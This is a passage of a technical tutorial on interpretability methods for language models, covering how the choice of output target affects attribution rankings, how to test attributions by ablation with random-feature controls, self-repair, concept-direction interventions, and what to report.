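Targets based on the output should also agree when the model has only two live options. The log-probability of the answer then has the same gradient as the logit difference, apart from a factor. The Kullback-Leibler divergence behaves similarly. If p* is the fixed distribution that the model should match, the direction that reduces the divergence fastest at the final residual stream is

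Σ_j (p*_j − p_j) u_j

If the answer t and a foil f are the only plausible tokens, this becomes (p*_t − p_t)(u_t − u_f), another multiple of the logit difference. The vectors generally point in different directions when there are more plausible tokens, as there were for Gemma-2-2B on the Dallas prompt.

Coarse units hide some of the remaining differences between the rankings under different targets. Suppose one attention head wrote the outputs of both "a city name comes next" and "say a capital" in the five-feature example. It would contribute 6 to Austin's centred logit and 2.5 to the difference from Dallas, ranking first under both targets. Splitting the head into its two features would put a different feature first under each target. This may be why Wiegreffe and colleagues found such similar rankings for sums and differences among heads. Coarse units don't guarantee similar rankings, however,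 since the MLPs in that study were just as coarse and their effects were mostly common to all the letters.

Attribution graphs have most of the features that lead to different results for different targets. They use fine units and a large vocabulary, they describe a single prompt without subtracting an altered one, and readers usually see only a short pruned list. The classifiers and patched attention heads that showed the most agreement differ from them in at least one of these ways. A concept direction can add further disagreement, because the model may not use it to predict the next token.

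## Checking a conclusion and reporting the target

An attribution describes one run of the model. Claiming that a feature made the model answer Austin goes further, because it implies that Austin would have been less likely without the feature. Ablating the feature tests this implication, provided that the analyst measures more than the target used to select the feature.

### How to run the test

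1. Compute the attribution for each target on the same prompt, and take the top drivers (perhaps ten) from each complete list before pruning.
2. Ablate each driver separately, then all of a target's drivers together.
3. After every run, record the answer's centred logit, the logit difference, the concept score and the probabilities of the most likely tokens in the whole vocabulary.
4. Repeat this with random features that were active at the same layer and position and wrote vectors of similar length.

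Zero is a natural replacement value for a sparse feature because the feature is off on most text. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an attention head or an MLP. They prefer the value from an altered prompt, which tends to keep the model closer to its normal activity.

The random features control for general damage. Removing any active feature disturbs the model, and this alone can move a logit difference towards zero, as it does in patching. Suppose ablating a driver lowers the difference by 0.5. If 40 of 100 random features lower it as much when ablated, the drop is no evidence for that driver. If only two do, general damage probably doesn't explain the drop.

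### The example continued

Suppose Austin and Dallas are the only possible answers in the invented example and all effects are linear. Austin's lead of 1.5 gives it a probability of 82%.

| Feature removed | Austin, centred logit | Austin minus Dallas | Concept score | Probability of Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 82% |
| "A city name comes next" | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 82% |
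| "Texas" | 6.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 73% |
| "Say a capital" | 7.5 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 27% |
| "Dallas" | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 95% |

Removing the city feature lowers Austin's centred logit more than any other ablation, but leaves the logit difference between Austin and Dallas unchanged. The analyst may say that the feature raised Austin's score, but not that it contributed to Austin's lead over Dallas. The feature can still matter to the answer, because it raises both cities relative to other tokens. Suppose a third token, which the feature does not affect, had a probability of 27%, and the two cities shared the rest in the same ratio as before. Removing the city feature would then cut Austin from 60% to 4% and raise the third token to 95%.

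"Texas" contributed to Austin's lead over Dallas, but the model did not need it to rank Austin higher. This conclusion does not extend to other foils, since "Texas" supplied 4 of the 5 logits by which Austin led Sacramento.

Without the "say a capital" feature, Dallas leads with 73%. The analyst can conclude that this feature was necessary for the model to favor Austin on this prompt, because removing it moved the logit difference past zero to −1.0, whereas general damage would only have moved it towards zero. But whether the feature is necessary depends on which other features are active. Removing the "Dallas" feature as well puts Austin back ahead by 0.5.

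If effects are linear, ablating a feature gives the same result as its attribution. In a real model the two can disagree, most simply when one cause can substitute for another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that is active whenever A or B is. When both are active, removing A alone changes nothing, although restoring A alone in a corrupted run would activate C. If C instead needs both A and B, removing either one deactivates it, and restoring only one does nothing. Ablation therefore tests whether a part is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, so a feature may still be a cause even if ablating it has no effect.

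### Why contribution and causal effect can differ

A threshold can also make a source's contribution differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose one source adds 5 to a feature's input and the other sources subtract 3, so both the input and the activation are 2. A linear attribution assigns the source 5, but removing it lowers the activation by only 2, because the activation cannot go below zero.

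*DeltaTrace* addresses this by replacing each local slope with the ratio between the changes that masking the prompt's tokens causes. In the example, the slope would be 2/5 instead of 1. However, the method masks all the chosen tokens at once and divides the effect among them, so a token's share may differ from the effect of masking it alone.

Contribution still often predicts causal effect well. In models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component feeds later attention heads or MLPs, then cut those connections and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between the score and this worsening ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. The scores involve no output token, so they don't show that one target predicts the effect of ablation better than another.

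### Comparing with a prompt that lacks the task

High credit is a poor guide for components in the first layer (layer 0), which, as mentioned earlier, receive it whether or not the prompt contains the task. Chen and colleagues showed this by matching each of 100 sentences of the indirect-object task with a sentence that has three different names, so that no name repeats. In GPT-2 small, they then traced which components feed the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These are some of the results for the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name:

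| Attention head | Role in the known circuit | Share of credit, task present | Share of credit, task absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Detects the repetition | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Detects the repetition | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Layer 1, head 8 | None | 6.15% | 7.71% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | None | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Detects the repetition | 10.82% | 14.65% |

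Two of the heads that detect the repetition lost more than 90% of their credit when the repetition disappeared. The layer-0 heads had larger shares of the credit and kept them. Someone who looked only at the task sentences would have ranked the layer-0 heads first and might have based an explanation on them.

A component whose credit stays stable may still play a part in the task. Head 1 in layer 0 belongs to the known circuit, but it writes at every position whether or not a name repeats, so this control cannot reveal its role. Head 8 in layer 1 also kept its credit, so the pattern is not confined to layer 0.

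A control can also change the interpretation of a single score. With John's logit minus Mary's as the target, the second "John" received 7.3% of the positive credit. On its own, this suggests that the token favours repeating the name. In the control sentences, however, a name in that position received 23.9% for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting a different name. The second "John" supported "John" even less than a name in that position normally supports a different name. This fits the known mechanism, which suppresses whichever name occurs twice.

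For the Dallas prompt, a suitable control might be "a large city in the state containing Dallas is", with Austin's centred logit still as the target. The "say a capital" feature should lose most of its contribution, while the city and "Texas" features should keep most of theirs. Some tasks have no such control. Chen and colleagues could not run the test on naming a later year because they had no matched prompt without that task.

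### When later components compensate

Ablation has a bias of its own, because later parts of the model may make up for what is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer during factual recall causes another to contribute more. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation for a single head as

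self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head's direct contribution falls from 2 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.6, the self-repair is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4. The paper found self-repair in several models on general text, though it was incomplete and noisy.

A part can therefore contribute a lot to the output even when ablating it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* asks whether responsibility for the output then lies with the layer that had the effect in the intact model or with the parts that replaced it. Attribution measures a part's contribution in the intact model, while ablation measures how well the model does without that part. One can separate the two by running each ablation twice, once with later components free to respond and once with their outputs fixed at the original values.

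In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) saw what looks like the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from copying a name, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its attention heads. Fewer than half as many heads were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

### Testing a circuit on the target that selected it

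A list of drivers chosen for one target has an advantage when the test uses the same target. In the invented example, the 80% rule selected "say a capital" and "Dallas" for the logit difference. Keeping only these two features leaves a lead of 1.0, two thirds of the original, but lowers Austin's centred logit from 9.5 to 2.5. In a full vocabulary, the reduced model might therefore not name a city at all.

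A second target would expose this failure, and a different kind of test might too. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses the logit difference by default but evaluates a circuit in six ways, because changing the form of ablation can change how a single score ranks discovery methods. Its tests include finding the circuit again from another sample of prompts and testing it on a related task.

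Testing on new prompts alone is not enough to check a conclusion. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found misrankings among circuits of equal size, even when the scoring and the test on held-out prompts used the same family of interventions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. A component can then use connections that the attribution did not select, which makes the circuit look better than it is. Keeping only the selected connections is a stricter test.

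*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* offers a useful second measure for cases where an ablation may promote an unexpected answer:

margin = score of the right answer − highest score among the other candidates

Unlike Austin minus Dallas, this margin is measured against Houston if Houston becomes the strongest rival. It still depends on the list of candidates, so the analyst also needs the full probabilities.

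The percentage of a target recovered can be especially unreliable on single prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that a standard normalised score, previously used mainly on tasks built by researchers, was unstable on MMLU, a general set of exam questions. Such scores usually divide by the gap between the original run and an altered one. When that gap is only 0.1 logits, an error of 0.2 logits changes the score by 200 percentage points, so it is safer to report the two raw values with the percentage.

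### Interventions that use an inactive pathway

Changing an activation along a concept direction can give misleading results by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers replace the value along the direction with its value from another prompt.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. For input 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). Replacing the value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for input 5 changes the hidden vector to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, as if the input had been 5. The replaced value carries information about the input because of the first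 entry, but it affects the output only through the second, which the network never normally uses. An attribution of the unmodified output gives all the credit to the third entry, so in this example it avoids the mistake of concluding from the intervention that the network normally uses this direction.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. An optimiser searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once inside the layer-8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then replaced the value along each direction with its value from a sentence with the names in the other order:

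| What they replaced | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

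Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks, because replacing the whole residual stream also reversed the average preference. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the method can find such a direction even where the layer has learned nothing relevant.

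Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They apply the test to the third entry of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the real pathway. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves 20% of the intervention's effect, so that pathway fails the test too.

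That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than before. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of the intervention requires, restores the whole effect, but it also does so for the misleading direction. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the check does not define a faithful representation. It can be more informative in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

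Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the logit difference. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the difference halves but the answer stays the same. Only 4.2% of the answers changed, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes half of the difference matters even if it changes few answers by itself. The average difference on their prompts was about 3.5, so halving it is a much larger change than in Wu and colleagues' extreme case. Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger for a second experiment, on recalled facts. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have encoded little more than the replacement answer.

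The two groups agree on the measurements for the indirect-object task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP. An analyst who tests a concept direction should therefore work in the residual stream where possible, replace the whole activation as a comparison, and report the logit difference and the share of answers that change.

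### What another output target cannot repair

An attribution graph freezes the model's attention patterns, whichever output target is chosen. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but did not show why the model attended to that word. Subtracting the logit of another name would not show this either.

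Their remedy is to attribute the attention score itself. Before the softmax, a head's score for reading one position from another is a product of the two residual streams. If each stream is a sum of features, the score becomes

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

where a_i and b_j are the activations of features at the reading position and the position read, v_i and v_j are their vectors, and W is the head's matrix for comparing the positions. The method divides the score among pairs of features instead of single ones. In the Sally example, the important heads looked for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature at the earlier "Sally", only where these heads compare positions, the model began to predict generic names for aunts.

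The method doesn't directly explain why one position got more attention than another, since the softmax makes each position's attention depend on the scores of the others. It also uses features of the residual stream instead of transcoders, so attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear.

Reconstruction error is the other gap. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's choice to "correct answer" features but could not fully explain how the model computed them, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions. Changing the target cannot make an error node interpretable, but it can change the node's share of the total contribution, so a low error share under one target does not guarantee a low share under another. Suppose the invented example also has an error node that contributes 1 to Austin's centred logit and −1 to Dallas's. The node accounts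 for about 10% of the total absolute contribution to Austin's centred logit, but 31% of the total for the logit difference.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to compute the same number and to see how far the conclusion depends on it. For the invented example, a complete report could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Formula | Austin's logit minus Dallas's, with the final normalisation fixed at its value on the prompt |
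| Centring | None needed, because the mean cancels |
| Foil and reason | Dallas, because the question names it and it is the only other answer in play |
| Layer | Final residual stream |
| Position | The last token of the prompt, "is" |
| Pruning threshold | The fewest features that reach 80% of the total absolute contribution |
| Drivers kept | "Say a capital" (+2.5) and "Dallas" (−1.5) |
| Share left to error nodes | 0% |
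| Second target | Austin's centred logit, which keeps "a city name comes next", "Texas" and "say a capital" |
| Ablation | Removing "say a capital" lowers Austin from 82% to 27%; removing "a city name comes next" leaves it at 82% |

For a concept direction, along with the formula, the report should state how the analyst built the direction, which examples they used, and what a score of zero means. For a real graph, the pruning entry needs separate thresholds for nodes and edges, and the ablation results should include the range for the random features.
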